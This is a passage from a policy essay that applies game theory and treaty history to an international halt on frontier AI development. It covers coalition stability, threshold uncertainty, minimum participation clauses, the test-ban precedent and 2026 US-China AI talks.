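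Stable treaties can also be small when countries choose how much to cut instead of facing an all-or-nothing choice. FAO, the food and agriculture agency of the United Nations, published a version of Barrett's model in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. Without a treaty, each country receives a payoff of 3,800. With three members, each member receives 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country would receive only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The three-member treaty achieves about 12 percent of the possible gain. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits in the same text, the stable number of members ranges from zero to all ten. According to Karp and Simon, laboratory tests of the simplest game moderately support the prediction that few countries will join.

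### Attempts to escape the result

Larger coalitions might be stable if the members move first, committing to a policy with knowledge of how outsiders will respond. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership. Barrett's 1994 simulations on this assumption produced stable coalitions of every size from two to all countries. *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* (Rubio and Ulph, 2006) pointed out that the simulations allowed emissions to fall below zero, which is impossible for a country that can only stop polluting. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2013) summarizes the later finding that no more than four countries form a stable coalition when emissions must stay positive.

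*International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) finds that larger coalitions do survive when members have cut their emissions to zero, which economists call the corner. A halt on frontier training is also a corner, since a state cannot train fewer than zero models, so the limit of four does not automatically apply to it. But moving first helps a coalition only if outsiders change their behaviour in response to the members, and in the linear model they never do.

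Eichner and Pethig added world markets for fuel and consumer goods to the model. Trade could make the stable coalition much larger, but total emissions were barely lower than without a treaty. A treaty may therefore achieve little even if it has many members.

Karp and Simon question the assumptions about cost. They show that a stable coalition never exceeds three countries if the cost of each further unit of restraint rises smoothly and ever more steeply, and every unit brings the same benefit. If that cost rises in steps instead, a stable coalition can be any size. A country that joins loses by taking on the members' burden but gains if its joining leads all of them to do more, and at a step they do much more.

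Suppose that twenty states consider a halt in two parts. Each member that bans the largest training runs bears a cost of 1.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. Each member that also closes down research on better training methods bears a further cost of 95 and gives every state a further 10. Nine members would adopt only the ban, because each closure would cost 95 and bring the nine a combined benefit of only 90. Ten members would adopt both parts, because each closure would then bring them 100. The tenth state joins because it gets 13.5 inside and 9 outside, and if any of the ten left, the rest would drop the closure. This coalition achieves half of the possible gain, far more than three states would in the smooth case. However, a coalition of two that adopted only the ban would also be stable, because a third state would get 1.5 inside and 2 outside. If states joined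 one at a time, membership could therefore stop at two. A minimum participation clause, under which obligations bind only once enough states have joined, is one way to avoid this.

Real states also differ from one another, which can help keep an agreement stable. McGinty (2007) simulated agreements among 20 dissimilar nations and found substantial cuts in emissions even when the gains from cooperation were large. In his model, an agreement is stable when the members' total payoff exceeds the sum of what each could get by leaving, because the members can then divide the total so that each prefers to stay.

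Differences in how much states value restraint can make an agreement more stable, as an example with three states shows. Suppose each state loses 10 by restraining, and two of them value any state's restraint at 8 while the third values it at 1. If all three restrain, their payoffs add up to 21. The third state could get 2 by leaving. Either of the other two would get nothing by leaving, because the remaining pair would value each act of restraint at only 9 and would stop restraining. The total of 21 is more than enough to give every state what it could get by leaving, although the first two would have to compensate the third. Now suppose all three value restraint equally, at 5.67. The total is still 21, but each could get 11.33 by leaving, or 34 in all, so no division of 21 would keep all three in the agreement.

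*The anti-paradox of cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2019) likewise finds that differences between countries can be an asset. *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* (Pavlova and de Zeeuw) finds that large coalitions can also be stable without payments, but only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution, and these countries contribute hardly anything. An AI halt might attract many states that would also contribute little, because they have few chips and no AI development to stop. Having them as members would not make up for the absence of a state that had something to give up.

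### Narrow but deep, or broad but shallow

A treaty can also attract members by asking less of them. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) drops the assumption that members care about one another's welfare as much as their own. In its model, the treaty sets the weight, between 0 and 1, that each member gives to the others' welfare. A treaty with a weight near 1 resembles the Kyoto Protocol, which imposed targets on its members, while one with a lower weight resembles the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries choose their own targets.

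In the linear model with 20 states, *c* = 10 and *b* = 3, the stable coalition has four members if they count each other's benefits as much as their own. If they count each other's benefits at half their own, restraint is worthwhile for them only when there are at least six members, so the stable size is six. The stable size rises to eleven at a quarter and to all twenty at an eighth, where each state gets 50.

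This result is probably too optimistic. The coalition of twenty holds because, if one state left, the other nineteen would give up restraint, even though they would get 47 each by continuing it. Barrett's objection about renegotiation applies here too, since the nineteen governments would have good reason to meet again and agree to continue.

Colombo and colleagues model the choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" agreements over time. When an agreement has a final date, membership grows as the date approaches, and members contribute until the agreement dissolves at some point before then. Deep agreements last longer, but shallow ones produce more welfare overall because many more countries take part. There is little evidence outside the model that the broad but shallow Paris approach works better. Colombo and colleagues mention share prices after the Paris conference, when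 the coal company Peabody Energy lost 11.3 percent.

A broad, shallow agreement can make sense for carbon emissions, because a small cut by many countries prevents some warming. With superintelligence, weak limits may not provide even partial protection. If a limit on training still lets a developer build a system that nobody can control, it would not make anyone safe, even with a hundred signatories. Early dissolution would also do more harm than in a climate agreement, since the halt has to last until someone has solved the problem that led to it. A broad, shallow agreement on reporting incidents or exchanging test results might be useful for other reasons, but it would not halt development.

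### When one builder endangers everyone

The linear model fits emissions better than superintelligence, because one superintelligence project could make the halt fail even if everyone else complied. A state able to build superintelligence is therefore pivotal, meaning its choice alone can decide whether the halt works.

Suppose twenty states are all capable of building the prohibited AI. Each loses 10 by holding back, and each gains 60 in safety if all twenty hold back but nothing if any one does not. When all hold back, each gets a net 50, as in the linear model with *b* = 3. A state that left this coalition would get 57 in the linear model, because the other nineteen would still protect it, but here it would get 0. A coalition of nineteen would be pointless, because its members would lose 10 each and be no safer. The only stable outcomes are that all twenty hold back or that none does,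 as in the assurance game.

In this version, the problem is trust rather than free-riding. Each state must judge how likely it is that every other capable state will comply, and that likelihood falls as the number of states grows. Suppose that each state has a 98 percent chance of complying, independently of the rest. The middle column below shows the chance that all the others comply. The right-hand column shows the probability of compliance each state would need for that chance to reach five sixths. That is the confidence a state needed in the earlier assurance game when being left behind was a disaster.

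| Number of capable states | Chance that all the others comply, at 98% each | Reliability needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 92% | 95.5% |
| 20 | 68% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 14% | 99.8% |

If each state is 98 percent reliable, ten is the largest number of capable states that meets the standard of five sixths. These figures illustrate how the mechanism works and are not estimates, because nobody knows how reliable any government would be. They also assume that violations are independent, which is doubtful. If violations tended to occur together, for instance because all the states relied on the same flawed inspections, the chance of full compliance would be higher than the table shows for the same individual reliability. But suspicion could also spread, because a government that doubted one member might prepare to race, and others would notice the preparations.

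Letting in states without advanced chips adds very little risk. If a halt has five capable members that are each 98 percent reliable, each of them can be 92 percent confident that the other four will comply. Adding ninety-five members that are each 99.99 percent reliable, because they lack the means to violate the halt, would lower that confidence only to 91 percent. Their membership would also extend the rules to the rented data centres and displaced researchers that they could host if they stayed out. Wide membership also adds legitimacy, since a ban that two powers impose on everyone else is easier to denounce than one that a hundred governments have accepted.

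A capable state is worth including even if it is unreliable. It endangers the members whether or not it joins, and it is presumably more likely to hold back if it has promised to and admits inspectors. The number in the table is the number of capable states in the world, including those that have not joined. That number will grow if the computing needed for a given level of capability keeps falling threefold a year, and a halt that depended on trust in four or five governments could come to depend on trust in twenty. Limits on research and on the spread of chips therefore protect trust among the members as well as slowing the technology.

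Capable states are not quite equally pivotal, since a state far behind that raced might still lose to a careful leader, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues. During a real halt, though, the laggard would have time to catch up. A government that thinks the danger is small would also still face the prisoner's dilemma. Members would still have an incentive to free-ride on the cost of inspections, and the linear model suggests that a few rich members would pay most of that cost.

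### Known and unknown danger points

If going too far would bring disaster on everyone, fear might hold a coalition together without penalties. In the model in Barrett (2013), *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, countries suffer a sudden large loss if their combined emissions cuts fall short of a threshold. When they know the exact threshold, and avoiding the loss is worth far more than it costs, they face a coordination game. Each is willing to do its share as long as the others do theirs, so a treaty only has to settle the shares. When avoiding the loss is worth less relative to the cost, free-riding returns.

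Barrett illustrates the favourable case with an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Groups of six players had €40 each and had to pay €120 between them. If a group fell short, each player had a 90 percent chance of losing whatever money they had left. The players could not communicate, and only five of ten groups succeeded. Barrett argues that a treaty under which each player paid €20 and kept €20 would have solved their problem. If one player left the treaty, the other five would do best by paying €84 together, and the deserter would have to pay the remaining €36 or risk losing everything. The deserter could expect to keep €4 either way, compared with €20 by staying, and so would have no reason to leave. Members of an AI halt could not deter desertion this way, because reducing their own restraint would not force a deserter to make up the difference.

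His main finding is that this good result depends on knowing where the threshold is. If countries are uncertain where it is, one country's last bit of effort only slightly lowers the probability of catastrophe, rather than determining whether it happens, and most of the benefit goes to other countries.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each to a common pool. Each chip contributed earned every member of the group €0.05. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. In the other three versions, the loss was uncertain (between €10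 and €20), the threshold was uncertain (between 100 and 200 chips), or both were.

| | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold known | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Threshold uncertain | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Eighteen of the twenty groups that knew the threshold succeeded, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than they had pledged. None of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold succeeded. The incentives explain the difference. When the threshold is known and the group is one chip short, buying that chip saves a player €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an additional €1 chip lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With the €0.05 that every chip earns,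 the player gets back €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group.

Uncertainty about the threshold also affected whether players kept their pledges. Of those who knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets, but 82 percent of their players gave less than they had pledged, or 75 percent if the loss was uncertain as well. Governments that announce great concern about AI and do little would fit this pattern.

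In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) calculated a limit on uncertainty for the same game. If the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips, doing one's share is worthwhile when the others do theirs. This limit is the loss divided by the difference between the price of an expensive chip and what the chip earns its buyer, or 15/(1 − 0.05). They then varied the range, again with ten groups of ten in each condition.

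| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

With the range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. Cooperation survived an uncertainty of about 3 percent either side of the middle value but collapsed at about 7 percent. Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* reports a similar sensitivity in an experiment with early warnings. Cooperation increased when a warning narrowed the threshold to between $108 and $132, but not when it narrowed the threshold to between $84 and $156, even though that removed 70 percent of the original uncertainty.

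The point at which AI would become uncontrollable, if there is one, is far less certain than that. Nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how many training operations would produce such a system. An exact figure would also soon be out of date, because algorithms improve threefold a year, which cuts the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a tenth about every five weeks. Unlike the students, governments also have no agreed range with agreed odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that players contributed least when they did not know the probabilities either. Groups did better when some members signalled early that they were willing to contribute, which is perhaps an argument for the leading AI powers to move before everyone else has agreed.

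In the experiment, players who did not know how bad the catastrophe would be cooperated as well as those who did. Governments may therefore not need to agree on whether uncontrolled AI would kill millions or everyone. But every loss in the experiment was large enough to be worth avoiding, and no player believed that it might be zero, whereas some governments may believe that AI might cause no loss at all.

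The experiments also differ from an AI halt in that players had to pool their contributions to reach a total, whereas a single state could pass AI's danger point by itself and would suffer the consequences with everyone else. That makes restraint more attractive than it was for the students, though uncertainty about where the danger point lies still weakens the incentive. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be any one of the next hundred steps in capability. A state that knew which step it was would refuse to take it as long as the catastrophe outweighed the benefit of one step. Without that knowledge, the state faces a 1 percent risk at the first step and will refuse only if the catastrophe is more than a hundred times as bad as the step is good. A government would therefore still refuse if it expected extinction, but would go ahead if it expected only a damaging accident.

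Experiments in which students play once for a few euros are weak evidence of how governments would behave. Still, several experiments agree with the theory, so it is unwise to rely on fear alone. An uncertain threshold does seem better than none, since players cooperate more when they face one, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Research that located the danger point could help a halt, but the experiments suggest that it would have to locate that point very precisely.

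A treaty can set an exact limit, such as the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, so that everyone knows what counts as a violation and states have a definite point to coordinate on. But exceeding that limit brings no automatic punishment, as crossing a natural threshold does. A training run slightly above 10²⁴ operations would almost certainly harm nobody, so each state could tell itself that a small excess was safe. The members would have to impose the consequences themselves, as Barrett and Dannenberg recommend for the climate, citing the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as the model.

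## Choosing the founding members and the point at which the halt takes effect

A treaty's limits bind nobody until it takes effect, so the treaty's drafters have to decide which states must join before it does. If they require too few, the first members may halt development while a capable rival continues, but the more states they require, the greater the risk that one reluctant parliament keeps the halt from starting.

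### Three founding coalitions

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) presents the halt as an alliance between rivals, probably led by the United States and China. It cites wartime precedents: Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia, the Chinese Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied with the Soviet Union after Germany invaded it. The essay describes as plausible a situation in which one of the two governments is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

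These examples include only alliances that formed. In the summer of 1939, Britain and France negotiated with the Soviet Union for an alliance against Germany, but the Soviet government signed a pact with Germany instead. It changed sides only when Germany invaded. A government that waited for equally clear proof of danger from AI might join too late. MIRI concedes that one could call the threat unclear and not truly external, but expects it to become clearer.

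A simpler argument for starting with the United States and China is that almost no other country is close to them in AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts China about seven months behind the United States and assumes that any state outside the agreement would be much weaker than either. An agreement between two governments is also easier to negotiate than one among thirty. But it would lack the legitimacy of a wide membership, and it would leave out some of the countries that make AI chips.

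Finke's own scenario is broader, with China and the members of NATO as signatories. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since he thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably end up signing. He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so states would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. NATO would bring in most of the rich democracies at once, and its members are already used to consulting one another. But it was formed to defend the North Atlantic, and its membership matches the AI industry poorly. It includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and many of its members have no frontier AI to stop.

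Having so many members would make the halt hard to start if all of them had to ratify first. NATO's 32 members and China make 33 states. If each independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying within some period, the chance that all of them did would be 18 percent. A similar requirement slowed NATO's own enlargement. Sweden applied in May 2022 but joined only in March 2024, because every existing member had to approve and Turkey and Hungary delayed their approval.

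A plan from 2025 begins without either superpower. It is meant for middle powers, which have some economic weight but no realistic prospect of building superintelligence. On its own, such a state can only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner of the race respects its sovereignty. Under the plan, middle powers would form a coalition whose obligations begin once its members account for at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. They would then press the superpowers to join, mainly through trade measures and sanctions. Before the coalition reaches that size, no government has to confront a superpower or face the consequences, but each can see how many others are willing to do so.

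The European Union and India could activate this agreement by themselves, since together they have about 21 percent of world GDP and 23 percent of world population. Without India, the population test is hard to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria together fall just short of it.

Such a coalition would contain no leading AI developer, so no frontier training run would stop when it took effect. It is better understood as a way to bring about a halt. The plan also depends heavily on timing, as is acknowledged in its text. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, even complete economic isolation may not dissuade it. But this is the only one of the three designs that others could act on if the United States and China will not begin.

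### What the chip-supply states control

Four places outside the United States and China supply things that makers of advanced AI chips cannot easily get elsewhere. The shares below are approximate figures for 2025.

| Place | What it supplies | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced processors (TSMC) | About 90% |
| Netherlands | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits (ASML) | 100% |
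| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data (SK Hynix, Samsung) | 80–90% |
| Japan | Light-sensitive coatings for advanced lithography, and the machines that apply them | About 90% |

The American firm Micron makes most of the remaining memory. Losing any one of these supplies would hurt, some sooner than others, but none of these losses would disable chips already in data centres. A shortage of memory would probably stop the assembly of new AI chips within months. Withholding lithography machines would take years to have its full effect, because existing factories would keep running as long as they could get parts and servicing.

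China is trying to become independent of these suppliers. Bessent said, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in November 2026, that Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they build their own industry, and he guessed that they are "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the suppliers could still slow a Chinese violation considerably. Their leverage over the United States is harder to use, because American firms supply essential parts and software to all four, and all four rely to some degree on American military protection.

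Taiwan also poses a legal problem. China regards it as a province and would be unlikely to sign a treaty that listed it as a state. The drafters could leave Taiwan off the list of parties and ask it to apply the rules through its own law, much as it already follows the NPT. Alternatively, they could list it under a name that avoids calling it a state, as the World Trade Organization did when it admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory".

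### How a minimum participation clause works

A minimum participation clause lets states ratify early without being bound until enough others have ratified. In the assurance game set out at the start, state A would hold back only if it trusted B enough. With the clause, A can ratify a treaty that binds it only if B ratifies too. If B ratifies, both hold back and A gets 4. If B does not, the treaty never takes effect, both race, and A gets 1, the same as if it had not ratified. A therefore loses nothing by ratifying first, even if it does not trust B to follow.

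The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where A gets 3 if both ratify and 1 otherwise. The clause removes the risk in joining, but once the treaty is in force, each side can still gain by cheating, getting 4 instead of 3. A government therefore has as much reason as before to doubt that its rival would comply.

With more states, the clause makes each one pivotal if the required number is high enough. In the linear model of the last section, restraint costs each of twenty states 10 and gives every state a benefit of 3. Without a clause, the stable treaty had four members. If the treaty takes effect only when all twenty have ratified, a state that stays out gets 0 instead of 50, so it joins. If fifteen are enough, each of the fifteen members gets 35 and each of the five outsiders gets 45. None of the fifteen wants to leave, because that would end the treaty, but every state would rather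 be one of the five, so they may all wait for the others to ratify.

The drawback of making states pivotal is that each one gets a veto, which it can sell. If all twenty must sign, the last signature is worth 950 in total to the other nineteen, and the last state could demand a large part of that. Russia did something of this kind with the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including industrial countries that together accounted for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with 36 percent, refused in 2001. That left just under 64 percent, of which Russia had 17, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

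The threat behind the clause also has to be believable. If nineteen of the twenty states have ratified and the last refuses, the nineteen could waive the requirement and get 47 each instead of nothing. A state that expects them to do so will stay out and get 57. This is a serious weakness in a greenhouse gas agreement, but in an AI halt it depends on which state is missing. China and the United States each have little reason to stop without the other, so each can believe that the other will not go ahead alone. If Portugal refuses, however, everybody knows that the rest would halt anyway. The clause should therefore name only the states without which the others would not proceed.

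Laboratory experiments suggest that this protection for early joiners increases participation less than one might expect. In a 1986 study, Robyn Dawes and colleagues gave $5 to each person in groups of seven. If enough of them gave up their money (three in some groups, five in others), all seven received $10, so anyone who had kept the $5 went home with $15. About half of the players gave. In another version, players got their money back if too few others contributed, which is the protection a minimum participation clause offers a state that ratifies early. Only about six in ten gave. A third version had no refund, but if enough players gave, the rest had to give up their $5 too, so that everyone ended with $10. Almost nine in ten players gave voluntarily under that rule.

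So players held back more because they hoped others would pay than because they feared wasting their money. A clause that requires only five of seven states to join lets each state keep hoping that others will join in its place. Requiring every capable state to join removes that hope, at least among those states, because none of them can benefit from the halt without joining. This is an argument for requiring all the states on a short list rather than most of the states on a long one.

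Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl found another obstacle in an experiment published in 2009. Players in groups of four could set up an organisation that bound its members to contribute, and those who had signed up then decided whether to go ahead. They often refused when somebody had stayed out, even when they would have earned more by proceeding, and most of the organisations that formed included all four players. Resentment of free-riders can prevent an agreement that would benefit its members. It can also make a threat not to proceed more credible than it would be if members considered only their own gains. Neither experiment had players who answered to voters or ministries, and the sums were small, so the results are better evidence about common motives than about governments.

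### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the standard example of a treaty whose conditions for taking effect were too strict. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and by 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified. It is still not in force, because Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 states named in an annex.

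The annex lists the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. This was sensible, since any of these states might one day build a bomb, and Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to be bound while India stayed free to test. The technical criterion also meant that the list included India, Pakistan and Israel without appearing to single them out.

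India, which had not agreed to join, still took offence at a text that kept the treaty from taking effect for anyone else without its signature. It blocked the treaty in the negotiating conference, which worked by consensus, so Australia had to take the text to the General Assembly. India has not signed, and neither have Pakistan and North Korea, which were also on the list. India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Pakistan followed within weeks, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

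China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, well short of the two thirds needed for ratification. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to mirror the American position. Several governments are waiting for others to act. Pakistan has tied its decision to India's, and most observers believe that China would follow the United States. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that no government acts first.

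The number of vetoes greatly affects a treaty's chance of taking effect. If each of the 44 had a 90 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all 44 would do so would be 1 percent. The treaty's chance of taking effect would have been 55 percent if any 40 ratifications had been enough, and 99 percent if any 35 had. Real decisions are not independent, as Russia's shows, but requiring slightly fewer ratifications would clearly have helped. The drawback is that the treaty could then have taken effect without India or the United States.

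The treaty has been of some use even though it is not in force. Its organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of seismic and other stations that detected all six North Korean tests, and no other country is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected site until the treaty is in force. The same delay would do more harm to a halt on AI development, which relies on inspections inside buildings because seismic stations thousands of kilometres away cannot detect a training run as they can a nuclear explosion.

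Waiting would also weaken the limits. The test-ban treaty could not have taken effect until two years after it opened for signature, even if every country had ratified it at once. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations at the end of a two-year wait would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. Companies could also use those two years to rush through their largest training runs. The United States and China could avoid some of this by applying the terms provisionally from the day they sign, as far as their own laws allow. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

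### Headcount, GDP or chips

The simplest threshold is a number of states. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and reached them in October 1996 without the United States, so it was due to enter into force six months later. Faced with the prospect of the convention starting without the United States as a member, the Senate approved it five days before that date. This kind of threshold can put pressure on a state that wants to join but has delayed. But the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which needed only 50 ratifications, has been in force since January 2021 and has no nuclear-armed members.

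Thresholds based on a share are more selective because they can make particular states indispensable. If a treaty takes effect only once its members hold a share *T* of some total, a state holding a share *s* is indispensable when *T* is greater than 1 − *s*. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found that about 75 percent of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. The table applies the rule to these figures and to rough figures for GDP and population.

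| Measure | United States | China | Threshold that makes both indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 4% | 17% | Above 96% |
| World GDP | 26% | 17% | Above 83% |
| Known AI computing power | 75% | 15% | Above 85% |

If the threshold is a share of world GDP, setting it high enough to require China would also let the European Union, or any other group of states with a combined 17 percent, block the halt. The middle-power plan sets it at 20 percent so that no state is indispensable. A GDP threshold also gives little weight to the states that matter for chip supply. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could together cut off nearly all new advanced AI chips, yet they have only about 7 percent of world GDP and less than 3 percent of the world's people.

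Computing power suits a halt best of the three. A threshold between 85 and 90 percent would require the United States and China to join, but nobody else. The threshold has to be set with care, because at 80 percent the halt could begin without China, and at 70 percent the United States could trigger it alone. Each country's share is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing power, and a government that wanted to look unimportant could under-report its chips. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* describes Chinese companies training models on American chips that they rent in Southeast Asia, and it is not obvious which country's share should include those chips.

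It would be simpler for the agreement to name the United States and China as countries that must ratify it before the halt takes effect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did something similar. It took effect in 1970, after ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which it named, and by any 40 other states. France and China stayed out until 1992, and the treaty worked tolerably without them. The halt agreement could perhaps also require ratification by a modest number of other states, for legitimacy. The chip-supply states should be part of the negotiations from the beginning, since the halt would be much easier to maintain with them. But the halt should not wait for states such as the Netherlands to ratify, because the United States and China would be safer if both stopped training, even without them.

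However, a list of names goes out of date. Finke notes that the fastest frontier data centre build so far took around four months, so a state that obtained the chips could become a serious contender within a year. If that happened before the halt took effect, two ratifications would no longer be enough, and the two powers would want a way to add the newcomer to the list. Both would have to agree to any addition, because otherwise either could back out by adding a state that would never ratify.

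### What states joined in 2026

Governments joined several AI bodies and declarations in 2026, none of which restricts the development of frontier models. In February, at a summit in Spain on the military use of AI, 35 of the 85 states attending signed a declaration of principles. The Netherlands and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. A further 29 states belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and shared governance. Joining either requires little of a government. Dozens of states will join something to do with AI, so a headcount is easy to reach and not very informative.

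The talks between the United States and China are more relevant, although they cover less. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in November. The White House version, reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), is nearly the same but calls the technology "super intelligence".

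Even the incident channel requires work that neither country has finished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. A halt would also need domestic reporting and agreed definitions, among other things. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

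The November meeting of Trump and Xi in Shenzhen produced the oral understanding on military decisions described earlier. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Investors would almost certainly expect a halt to destroy that much value. The next round of the official dialogue was set for 27 November, and preparations were under way, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. No public account of its outcome seems to have appeared by early December.

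In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump finds it easier to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead. That confidence is a fragile basis for a halt, since it would fade if China caught up. Relations have also cooled since the summit. China described the new American limits on renting chips abroad as "economic coercion", and in early December the US government warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business that Reuters mentions.

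## Rewards for members and trade penalties for outsiders

A government that would not halt AI development for safety alone might still do so if members received some other benefit or outsiders faced a penalty. Safety cannot serve as the reward, because a halt protects outsiders as much as members. In the linear model with twenty states, a member that leaves a full coalition saves 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. All twenty would stay if each member received a reward worth more than 7 that outsiders could not get, or if any state outside faced a penalty of more than 7.

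Members must pay for rewards as long as the halt lasts, and the cost grows with every state that joins. Trade penalties cost members the most at the start, when many of their trading partners are still outsiders, and nothing once every state has joined. It therefore makes sense to begin with rewards and add penalties later. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, which presents a mathematical model of cooperation, also finds that the best policy is to use only rewards while few cooperate and punishment once enough do, but it notes that punishment is very difficult to carry out in international agreements.

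### What members could receive

The most natural reward is computing power. The MIRI draft would halt the advance of AI while, as Scher and colleagues put it, preserving access to current, safe applications. In its post on non-member states, MIRI's governance team proposes letting members use the coalition's supervised clusters for socially beneficial work. A country with few chips of its own could then run, say, a diagnostic service for its hospitals. If the country left, the coalition could cut off this access within minutes, whereas it could not take back money already paid. But the reward loses value as computing becomes easier to get. If a holdout rents out chips cheaply, or if good models can eventually run on a few chips, supervised access will give countries little reason to join or stay.

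MIRI's team also wants richer members to help cover poorer members' costs, and it expects the United States and China to pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive. This makes joining cheaper for small states, but it also gives them a reason to wait, since a state that joins late avoids the expensive years. The founders could reduce that incentive by offering the best terms only to states that join by a certain date.

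Some governments care more about protection than money. American security guarantees are one reason why Japan and South Korea have not built nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A guarantee to members of a halt would have to promise action before a rival finished building superintelligence, because afterwards the guarantors would be as helpless as the state they had promised to protect.

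### How large a payment would have to be

In the earlier example of a leader and a close laggard, with *C*, the badness of a catastrophe, at 2, the laggard needed a reward of slightly more than 0.07 of the value of a safe win to stay in the agreement. A mutual pause was worth 0.41 more to the leader than a race, so the leader could provide this reward and still be about 0.34 better off.

The payment has to match what the laggard could get by breaking the agreement, whether or not the result looks fair. A payment of 0.035 would give both states the same gain from a mutual pause, but the laggard would still do better by racing alone.

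The leader's payment also has an upper limit, because the leader expects only 0.22 more from pausing alongside the laggard than from racing alone. If it has to pay more than that, it will be tempted to stop paying and race. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these limits for other values of *C*.

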